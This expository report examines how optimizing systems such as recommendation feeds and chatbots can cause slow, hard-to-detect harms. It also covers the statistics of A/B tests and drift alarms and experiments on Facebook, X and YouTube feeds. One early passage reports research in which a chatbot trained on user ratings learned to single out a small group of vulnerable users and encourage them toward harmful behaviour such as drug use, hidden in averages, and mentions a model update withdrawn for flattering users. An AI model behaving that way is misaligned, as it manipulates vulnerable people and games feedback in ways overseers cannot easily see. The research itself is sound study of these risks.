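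Optimizing for longer-term results, the obvious remedy for short tests, can give a system an incentive to change people's tastes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. With his original tastes, Bob rates the first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he rates each later one at +100. The total after *H* steps is 100(*H* − 2), so converting Bob beats leaving him alone over any period longer than two steps. Shortening the period can create other incentives to influence him. They compare eight possible objectives for people whose tastes change, and find that all of them either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

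Having people make the long-term decisions doesn't avoid the problem either. A team that runs year-long tests and keeps the feed with the highest engagement is doing by hand what the outer loop did in Krueger's experiments. A longer test helps only if the team also measures something the feed can't improve by changing its users' tastes.

Language models can also exploit differences between users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who were discussing personal problems. Some of these users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behavior, such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in their background and encourage the harmful behavior, while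 treating everyone else appropriately. An average over all users would barely show this. These users were simulated, but training on real ratings can also reward the wrong behavior. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, trained partly on such ratings, because it flattered people.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a system has changed someone's tastes or merely discovered them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that celebrity videos urging people to go to bed raised late-night use of a video app by 14.75 percent. They attribute the increase to the recommender learning that users already liked celebrity content. If they are right, people could stay up later without their tastes changing.

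*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift people's preferences, both at each step and in total. The limit on the total is needed because small permitted shifts can add up. The proposal still requires a way to measure preferences and a baseline to measure them against.

### Don't competition and bureaucracy do the same?

None of these mechanisms requires software. Neth points out that people who care about education end up measuring test scores, and that a university department that rewards publication counts will get many versions of the same paper. Zuckerberg's note compares the appeal of borderline content to that of cable news and tabloids, which have relied on sensational stories for more than a century. A skeptic could fairly say that algorithms only do what newspapers and ministries have always done.

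Harms from optimizing an incomplete proxy are harder to correct when the system acts quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep benefiting from such a proxy if they regularly revise it to cover whatever currently matters most, and if the system doesn't waste resources. The guarantee holds only while the world stays close to its state at the last revision. If a system changes the world by at most *ε* a day and people revise the proxy every *δ* days, the world can change by up to *εδ* between revisions. Suppose a proxy is reliable for the first 10 units of change and managers review it every 90 days. A bureaucracy that causes 0.02 units of change a day will have caused 1.8 units by the first review. Software that works ten times as fast will have caused 18 units, and the proxy will have stopped being reliable around day 50.

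Neth doubts that people could make these revisions at all, because they would have to know how much each missing quantity matters, and they used a proxy because they couldn't measure that. He also considers the simpler rule of stopping when things get worse, but people may not notice in time if the effects are delayed, and they may not know whether the optimizer is to blame. Bureaucracies face these difficulties too, though a slower institution leaves more time to overcome them.

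When a company operates at a larger scale, its mistakes reach more people, and it can also find and exploit much smaller gains. The smallest effect a test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in it, so a platform that tests on 100 million users can detect effects a hundred times smaller than a shop that tests on 10,000 customers. The platform can therefore collect thousands of tiny improvements that the shop's tests would miss. The same data could reveal equally tiny harms, but only in the quantities that the company records.

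When one system makes decisions for everyone, its mistakes don't cancel out the way independent mistakes do. If 10,000 newspaper editors each misjudge their readers by one unit in a random direction, the average error is typically about a hundredth of a unit. A single ranking system that makes the same one-unit mistake for all those readers has an average error of a full unit. Using one system may also leave no unaffected readers for comparison. This argument is weaker when the editors all face the same temptation, as tabloid editors do, because they then err in the same direction too.

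Uniformity also makes harms easier to fix. Nobody could have persuaded every tabloid to tone down its front page, but Facebook could change the ranking for two billion people once it decided to measure how close each post came to breaking its content rules.

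## Why alarms tuned for sudden failures miss slow change

A harm can grow unnoticed even when it is being measured. Most alarms compare the latest figure with an earlier one and go off when the difference is large relative to ordinary variation. If a bad release doubles an app's crash rate overnight, the alarm will go off within the day. But if the crash rate doubles over a year, each day's increase is far smaller than the normal day-to-day variation, so the alarm may never go off.

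### How many users a test needs

The statistical power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. Engineers typically aim for 80 percent power and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. An A/B test that meets both standards needs roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

users in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across users and δ is the true difference between the groups. The 16 is a rounded value of 2(1.96 + 0.84)². A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, a further 0.84 gives it an 80 percent chance of getting there, and the 2 reflects the noise in both groups.

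Suppose a harm affects 1 percent of an app's users, and each update raises that share by a relative 0.2 percent, so the first takes it from 1 percent to 1.002 percent. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099 here, and δ is 0.00002. The formula gives about 400 million users per group, so a company with a billion users would need most of them to test one update.

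After fifty such updates, the harm has risen by about 10 percent and affects 1.1 percent of users. Detecting this increase by comparing the final version directly with the original would take only about 150,000 users per group. The total effect is about fifty times as large as the effect of one update, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting the total takes about 1/2,500 as many users.

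A test of more realistic size, with a million users per group, would be almost useless for detecting harm from a single update. It would give a significant result 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an update that does nothing. About a third of those results would wrongly suggest that the update had reduced the harm. Over all fifty tests, the company should expect 1.7 warnings of increased harm, which is too close to distinguish from the 1.25 expected if every update were harmless.

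Adding up the fifty results has limited value because their random errors add up too. The error in the total is about seven times the error in one test, so each test would need about 8 million users per group to reveal the 10 percent rise. Keeping a long-run holdout on the original version and comparing once at the end takes far fewer users.

### Shewhart and CUSUM charts

Engineers use control charts to track a single quantity over time. Walter Shewhart invented them for manufacturing at Bell Labs in the 1920s. A Shewhart chart plots each new measurement against the normal mean and raises an alarm whenever one is more than three standard deviations away.

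Engineers judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of periods before an alarm. The average should be long when nothing has changed, since every alarm is then false, and short after a change. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, a Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 periods.

If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, each measurement still has only about a 0.6 percent chance of crossing a limit, so the alarm takes 155 periods on average to sound. The basic chart checks each reading separately, so twenty slightly high readings in a row trigger nothing if none crosses the limit.

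The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Let *yᵢ* be the distance of measurement *i* above the normal mean, in standard deviations. The total starts at zero and follows the recursion

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The chart gives an alarm when Cᵢ exceeds a level *h*. A second total does the same for decreases. Subtracting *k* each period keeps ordinary noise from building up, and replacing negative totals with zero stops a long run of good results from offsetting a later run of bad ones.

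For example, with *k* = 0.5, readings of 0.9, 1.1, 0.3 and 1.4 bring the total to 0.4, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.7. All four readings are less than half the Shewhart limit of 3, but if they keep repeating, the total passes 5 on the twelfth reading.

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for both charts, using *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 for the CUSUM chart:

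| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart (periods) | CUSUM chart (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run both.

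Lowering *h* detects shifts sooner but causes more false alarms. By a standard approximation, lowering it from 5 to 4 would cut the delay for the half-deviation shift from 38 periods to about 27, but would bring a false alarm every 170 periods instead of every 465. That may be tolerable for one quantity, but a company that checks 1,000 quantities a day would get about six false alarms a day instead of two. Engineers who have to investigate each one have a good reason to make their alarms less sensitive.

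Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the size of the shift the chart is meant to catch. A small *k* suits small shifts but makes the chart slower to react to large ones. The chart in the table is therefore tuned for a shift of one standard deviation, and it takes about 139 periods to detect a shift a quarter that size. With weekly data, that is more than two and a half years.

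### The rolling-baseline trap

These run lengths assume that engineers know the normal mean and keep comparing against it. In practice, many alarms compare today with last week.

Suppose 2 percent of an app's users report a problem each day, and the rate rises by 0.005 percentage points a day. Random variation moves the daily figure by about 0.1 points, twenty times as much. The rise would still be easy to catch against a fixed baseline of 2 percent. A Shewhart chart would typically give an alarm in about a month, and a CUSUM chart in about three weeks.

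But suppose an engineer compares each day with the average of the previous seven. That average reflects the rate four days earlier, so the expected gap is 4 × 0.005, or 0.02 points. The gap is still 0.02 points in the twelfth month, when the rate has nearly doubled to 3.8 percent. A Shewhart chart of this gap would give an alarm roughly every 315 days, compared with every 370 if nothing were wrong. A CUSUM chart with *k* = 0.5 would do little better, because it subtracts more each day than the drift adds.

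If a quantity rises by *r* a day and the baseline is the average of the previous *w* days, the gap between the quantity and its baseline settles at *r*(*w* + 1)/2. An alarm with threshold *T* will therefore miss any steady rise slower than 2*T*/(*w* + 1), unless noise triggers it. With a threshold of 0.3 percentage points and a seven-day baseline, the limit is 0.075 points a day. A rise just under that limit would take a rate from 2 percent to about 29 percent in a year.

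Rolling baselines prevent alarms about normal seasonal change. A retailer that compared every day in December with the previous July would get alarms all month. Large datasets make the problem worse, because even trivial differences from a fixed baseline become statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for changed data was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. A fixed baseline is useful only if someone also decides how much total change is too much.

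At least one recent production system has this problem. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe software that a team at the retailer Target built to check product recommendations, search results and offers. Every four hours, a language model scores a sample of recommendations for relevance from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less triggers an alert. Diapers and oven cleaner each scored 1 when recommended to someone looking at flavored beer.

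MOSS exposed two defects, one of which mainly affected rarely viewed products in a few categories. Average click or purchase rates could easily have hidden that defect because those products made up a small share of traffic.

The system also has two checks for drift, both of which use rolling baselines. One warns if the mean score of the latest run is 1.5 points below the average of the past seven days. The other, which the team designed to catch slow erosion, warns if the 7-day average score is 1.0 point below the 30-day average, or if the share of low-scoring recommendations is 10 percentage points higher over the same comparison.

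The design limits what the slow check can detect. Suppose the mean score falls by *r* points a day. The 7-day average then roughly equals the score from 3.5 days ago, and the 30-day average, which appears to include the latest week, roughly equals the score from 15 days ago. The gap between them is about 11.5*r*, so it reaches 1.0 only if the score falls by at least 0.087 points a day. Leaving the latest week out of the 30-day average would lower this minimum rate only to 0.067.

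A decline of 0.04 points a day would produce a gap of 0.46, less than half the warning level. Over 90 days, recommendations that began with a mean score of 6.5, about the average for substitute products in one run, would fall to 2.9. The average recommendation would then score low enough to trigger its own alert. By the same calculation, the share of low-scoring recommendations could rise by up to 0.87 percentage points a day, or 26 points a month, without triggering a warning from the slow check.

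Reviewers might well notice the growing number of individual alerts before then. Nesen and colleagues also intend the drift checks to be used alongside periodic rescoring of a fixed set of examples. Rescoring shows whether the language model's standards have changed, but it can't show whether the recommendations are getting worse, because the examples stay the same. Comparing the 7-day average with the score at launch would reveal a one-point drop in about four weeks.

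All of this follows from the published design, and no one has observed such a failure. Nesen and colleagues describe the thresholds as initial heuristics and have not yet measured how quickly the checks catch drift or how often they give false alarms.

The team has also had problems with too many alerts. On a set of recommendations that human reviewers had labeled, the language model caught 75 percent of the bad ones with the team's original instructions and 58 percent with the version the team put into production. The team preferred the production version partly because it kept the number of alerts within what reviewers could handle.

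### Drift in simulated robots

A fixed baseline doesn't shift along with a slow change, but an alarm that uses one can still miss it. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested alarms with fixed baselines on four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Unusually large prediction errors suggest that something has changed.

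Each trial lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and provided the baseline. Hong then added an error to the robot's velocity readings and increased the error by ε at every step. The experiment covered 16 values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 trials for each combination of robot, alarm and ε. One type of alarm tracked a moving average of the prediction errors, another tracked their variance, and a third flagged errors that would be rare in normal operation.

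Every type of alarm had a sharp threshold, with the detection rate jumping from about 0 to about 100 percent over a narrow range as ε increased. The threshold depended on the robot and the alarm's settings. For one robot, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 across versions of the moving-average alarm. Larger world models made more accurate predictions but didn't lower the threshold. The alarm compared each error with the normal variation in errors, which shrank as the model improved.

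The threshold probably also depends on the length of the trial. At ε = 0.0003, the added error reaches 0.21 after 700 steps. A drift a third as fast would take 2,100 steps to reach the same size, and the alarm might catch it then. With a fixed baseline, the alarm may often catch slow drift eventually, but the delay is still a serious problem if harm builds up in the meantime.

Hong also tried an error that swung up and down every 100 steps. No alarm detected it at any strength, even 0.5. Hong attributes this to the upward and downward errors cancelling, which seems incomplete because the alarms used squared prediction errors, and those can't cancel. Hong also reports that at ε = 0.01 the growing drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while the oscillation left it almost unchanged. That comparison is uneven because the growing drift had reached 7 by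 the end, while the oscillation never exceeded 0.01. But the failure to detect swings of 0.5 is harder to dismiss. An effect that averages to zero can still be harmful, such as alternating between five and eleven hours of sleep.

Some robots fell over before any alarm went off. At ε = 0.05, the one-legged Hopper robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the alarms needed about 50 steps of drifting data. Stronger drifts set off the alarms before the robot fell. Hopper is an extreme case, because it falls in about half of trials even with almost no drift, and two sturdier robots didn't show this pattern. Still, it illustrates a risk for any slow build-up that ends in a crash, such as investment funds drifting into the same positions. The crash can come before an alarm has enough data to detect the build-up.

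In the study, CUSUM charts gave false alarms in more than 95 percent of trials without drift, and Hong concludes that they are fundamentally unsuited to monitoring a world model's errors. The charts assume that the noise stays stable, but these prediction errors vary even when nothing is wrong. A running total is very sensitive to such mistaken assumptions. If engineers set the baseline one standard deviation too low, the chart in the table above will give an alarm about every 10 periods even though nothing has changed.

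Other evidence suggests calibration can fix much of this. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, used CUSUM to monitor AI models that estimate the state of a radio channel. They set the alarm level using 100 periods of normal data, and the method met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 simulated cases. Allowing for unusually frequent extreme values raised this to 128, and doubling the normal data raised it to all 135. So Hong's result may be due more to how that chart was calibrated than to CUSUM in general. The radio simulations had an advantage, though, because their periods were approximately independent, while successive measurements from one real phone usually aren't.

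CUSUM has a real advantage over a Shewhart chart under textbook conditions, but it did not do especially well in a broader comparison. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted known changes into seven real datasets and tested 14 detection methods. Most methods did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. For gradual changes, CUSUM's average rank ranged from 6.3 to 11.9 out of 14, depending on the type of change.

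Even this benchmark's changes were easier to detect than most slow-onset harms. Its gradual changes mixed old and new data in shifting proportions, and it left out quantities that change continuously. The detectors also received immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Outside a benchmark, the true outcome, or label, may take months to arrive. A bank approves a loan long before it learns whether the borrower will default. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested how such delays affect an alarm.

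In one study, researchers trained a model on a mental health survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment. They then simulated a gradual change in which people whose mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek treatment. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, or roughly a month, the model's precision (the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment) fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

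The alarm was set to go off when precision fell more than 0.05 below its starting level. The results depended heavily on the delay:

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 (about day 10) |
| One week | Step 10 (about day 17) |
| One month | None within 20 steps |
| One year | None within 20 steps |

Lafrance and colleagues also tried three kinds of monitor that need no labels because they check only for changes in the data. None gave a reliable alarm. One went off sporadically, even when there was almost no drift. This is expected because people's survey answers looked the same as before, and only the relationship between those answers and treatment had changed.

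The longer delays produced no alarms partly because the simulation ended too early. A delay only moves each alarm later, so a longer simulation would have produced an alarm around day 40 with a one-month delay and around day 375 with a one-year delay. The alarm at step 6 was also partly due to chance, because precision recovered for the next three steps before falling again. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm caused by waiting than about the exact day an alarm would go off.

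The harm done before an alarm can grow faster than the delay. If the daily harm rises steadily from zero, the total harm is proportional to the square of the elapsed time. An alarm on day 40 instead of day 10 comes four times as late, after 16 times as much harm.

While they wait for labels, engineers often rely on substitutes. One method estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. If the model is 70 percent confident on average, engineers assume that about 70 percent of its answers are right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that this works only while the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and that drift tends to break that match, so the estimate is least reliable during drift, when engineers most need it.

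Even prompt and accurate labels won't help if engineers track the wrong measure of performance. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their estimates of the risk itself became less accurate. An alarm based on ranking would have missed this decline. If a model reported half of every patient's true risk, for example, it would still rank them all correctly, but a doctor who relied on it to treat patients above a 20 percent risk would miss those whose true risk was between 20 and 40 percent.

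## Recommendation feeds and gradual change in their users

Recommendation feeds offer some of the best evidence on whether an optimizing system gradually changes its users, because researchers can randomly assign some users a different feed and compare them with the rest. Since 2020, researchers have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). Most found small political effects or none, but the experiments lasted between a week and six months, and many people have used these feeds for more than a decade.

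### How a feed ranks posts

To fill a feed, a platform collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and often some from strangers. A model trained on past behavior predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. The platform gives each type of reaction a weight and sorts the posts by

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction *i* and wᵢ is its weight. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm also predicted how long a user would watch a video.

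The choice of weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it, and a 5 percent chance of liking a political argument and a 3 percent chance of commenting on it. If likes and comments count equally, the photo scores 0.21 and the argument 0.08, so the photo ranks higher. If a comment counts 30 times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.50 and the argument 0.95, so the argument ranks higher.

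Users' reactions then become training data for the next version of the model, which creates a loop. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of sports and political posts, and a user clicks on 10 percent of the sports posts and 11 percent of the political ones. Each week the platform sets each topic's share of the feed in proportion to its clicks the week before. The ratio of political to sports posts then grows by 10 percent a week. Political posts make up 52 percent of the feed after one week, 72 percent after ten weeks and more than 99 percent after a year, even though the user's tastes haven't changed. Real platforms deliberately add variety, which can slow or stop this. But if seeing more politics also makes the user more interested in it, as in the simulations described earlier, the loop speeds up.

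### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's algorithm at first optimized for clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 the company announced that it would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that get people talking to each other. Facebook presented the change as good for users' well-being.

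In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. They showed that a like earned a post one point under the new system, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty. Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content, because publishers and parties had learned that angry posts reached more people. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change.

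That estimate came from politicians, who had reason to blame Facebook for their own tone. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before the company existed. No outside experiment tested the change, so nobody knows how much nastier it made politics on Facebook.

The Polish example shows how an A/B test could miss this kind of harm. If a party responds to the new ranking by posting more attacks, users in both groups see them, so the difference between the groups leaves out much of the damage.

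### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic feed of each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and had the user rate every tweet.

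The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Readers reported more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The researchers asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they were shown. The algorithm's choices scored slightly higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to what these users wanted from political content.

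To rank by what people say they want, the researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

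The study measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion. It showed that the algorithm selected more divisive material, but people might forget each tweet within the hour. Finding out whether months of such material change people requires a different kind of experiment.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Yet the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge,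 issue polarization, or affective polarization (hostility between supporters of opposing parties).

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two related Facebook experiments. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Both changed what people saw but did not measurably change polarization.

The researchers offered several explanations for finding no effect. Three months might have been too short, and posts might still have reached the chronological group through friends who used the algorithm. Politics is also a small part of what most people see on Facebook, and minds are hard to change during a presidential campaign.

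Researchers then disputed what the chronological feed had been compared with. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, during the experiment, to reduce the spread of voter fraud claims. The published study did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during this period.

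Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, and that drop lasted throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22 percent. The correction could be larger or smaller, because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment.

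The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation, but it weakens the finding about attitudes less. The two feeds differed in many other ways, and those differences didn't change people's attitudes either. Still, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic one, so it can't establish what three months of the normal algorithm would have done.

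A later result from the project has the same problem. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut people's exposure to repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70 percent for several months and found no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of it. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, notes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this meant removing only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

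Rizoiu also points to a detection threshold in the study, which counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it twice. The experiment therefore left everything they missed in the feed. For COVID vaccines, one estimate put the total impact of unflagged misleading posts at 46 times that of the posts fact-checkers flagged.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who already used it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested introducing an algorithmic feed to people who had been using a chronological one. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to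 use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Before the experiment, 3,759 of them had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users. In each case they compared people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones. Positive numbers on the political questions mean a shift toward conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

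| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

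A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2 percent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People didn't become more likely to call themselves Republicans.

The positive finding comes from the smaller group, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21. A group of this size gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.12. If the true effect were only 0.06, the experiment would probably have missed it, and any statistically significant estimate would have been too high. So the effect is probably real, but the estimate of 0.12 may be too high.

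The finding of no effect comes from the group three times as large, so low statistical power can't easily explain it. The published figures imply that switching the algorithm off moved people somewhere between 0.03 standard deviations in the liberal direction and 0.06 in the conservative direction, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

Results for smaller subgroups are much less reliable. The shift seemed to occur among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. But splitting the 1,206 people by party leaves roughly 600 in each group, with about 300 of them in each arm of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

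### Why switching off can miss a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because the algorithm changed whom people followed. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one had 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations and 27 percent more from political activists. It also had 20 percent more conservative posts and 3 percent more liberal posts.

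People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that a purely chronological feed would show these people 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm would therefore not have removed those extra posts.

A switch-off test like Meta's could find no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's views. Suppose an algorithm permanently shifts its users' views by 0.12 standard deviations. A switch-on test compares shifted users with unshifted ones, so it finds the full 0.12. In a switch-off test, both groups have already shifted because they used the algorithm beforehand, so the difference is zero. If half of the shift instead wears off during the test, the difference is 0.06. A switch-off test therefore measures only how much of an effect fades before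 the test ends. Similarly, asking half of a group of lifelong smokers to quit for three months would reveal little about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

Milli's team acknowledges that their comparison has a version of this problem too. People may have followed some of the accounts in the chronological feed because the algorithm recommended them, so the feed isn't necessarily a neutral baseline.

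Experiments in which people leave a platform are consistent with this explanation, since people who deactivate their accounts also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. A similar experiment before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance.

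The claim of persistence calls for caution because no one in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim combines results from two groups, one of which had deliberately chosen the chronological feed. That group was older, whiter and more educated. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also differ in personality or in how much control they want over what they read.

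Persistence also isn't needed to explain why Meta's researchers found no change in affective polarization. On X, affective polarization didn't change even when people switched the algorithm on, so there was no lasting change for a switch-off test to miss. Persistence could still explain why Meta's researchers found no change in opinions on issues, but nobody has published a switch-on experiment on Facebook that would test this. In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, an account of the Meta project, a researcher accepts that social media may have created polarization in the past even if changing the feed now won't undo it.

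### Reordering the posts

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is an imprecise test of whether hostile posts make people hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this more directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down. These posts made up about 11 percent of a typical participant's feed.

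The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people, whose feeds were left unchanged for three of those days. Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Showing them fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.1 degrees, and showing them more lowered it by 2.5. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry while scrolling, and those who saw more felt angrier, but these effects had faded by the final survey. About 74 percent said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which suggests that a feed can change people's feelings without their noticing the cause.

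Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This conveys their size, but a week of scrolling does three years' worth of damage only if the effect lasts. Both estimates are also imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero.

A longer experiment found a far smaller shift than the roughly 55 degrees that such effects would produce if they added up every week for 26 weeks. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two replaced political posts with ones that either challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news. On average, the algorithms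 narrowed the gap between users' warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered the study's overall index of polarization by only 0.027 standard deviations.

The effect after months was no larger than the effect after a week, although the two experiments changed the feeds in different ways and used different measures, and Stray's team couldn't alter what people saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues suspect that users had fully adjusted by the end and that the effect would last as long as the new ranking did. They also think changing the ranking for every user would have a larger effect, because people who post would adapt to it. Facebook's documents about the 2018 change make that plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

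The new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. X's own ranking evidently didn't maximize the time people spent there, so at least some of its divisiveness earned the company nothing. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the algorithms that added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

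### YouTube and the rabbit hole

Later studies gave little support to the once common belief that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step toward extremist videos. This pattern, known as the rabbit hole, would be a clear case of slow-onset harm. Milli and colleagues summarize the studies as finding that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. In a 2024 study, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts that copied real users' viewing histories and then watched only what YouTube recommended. On average, these accounts ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real users chose.

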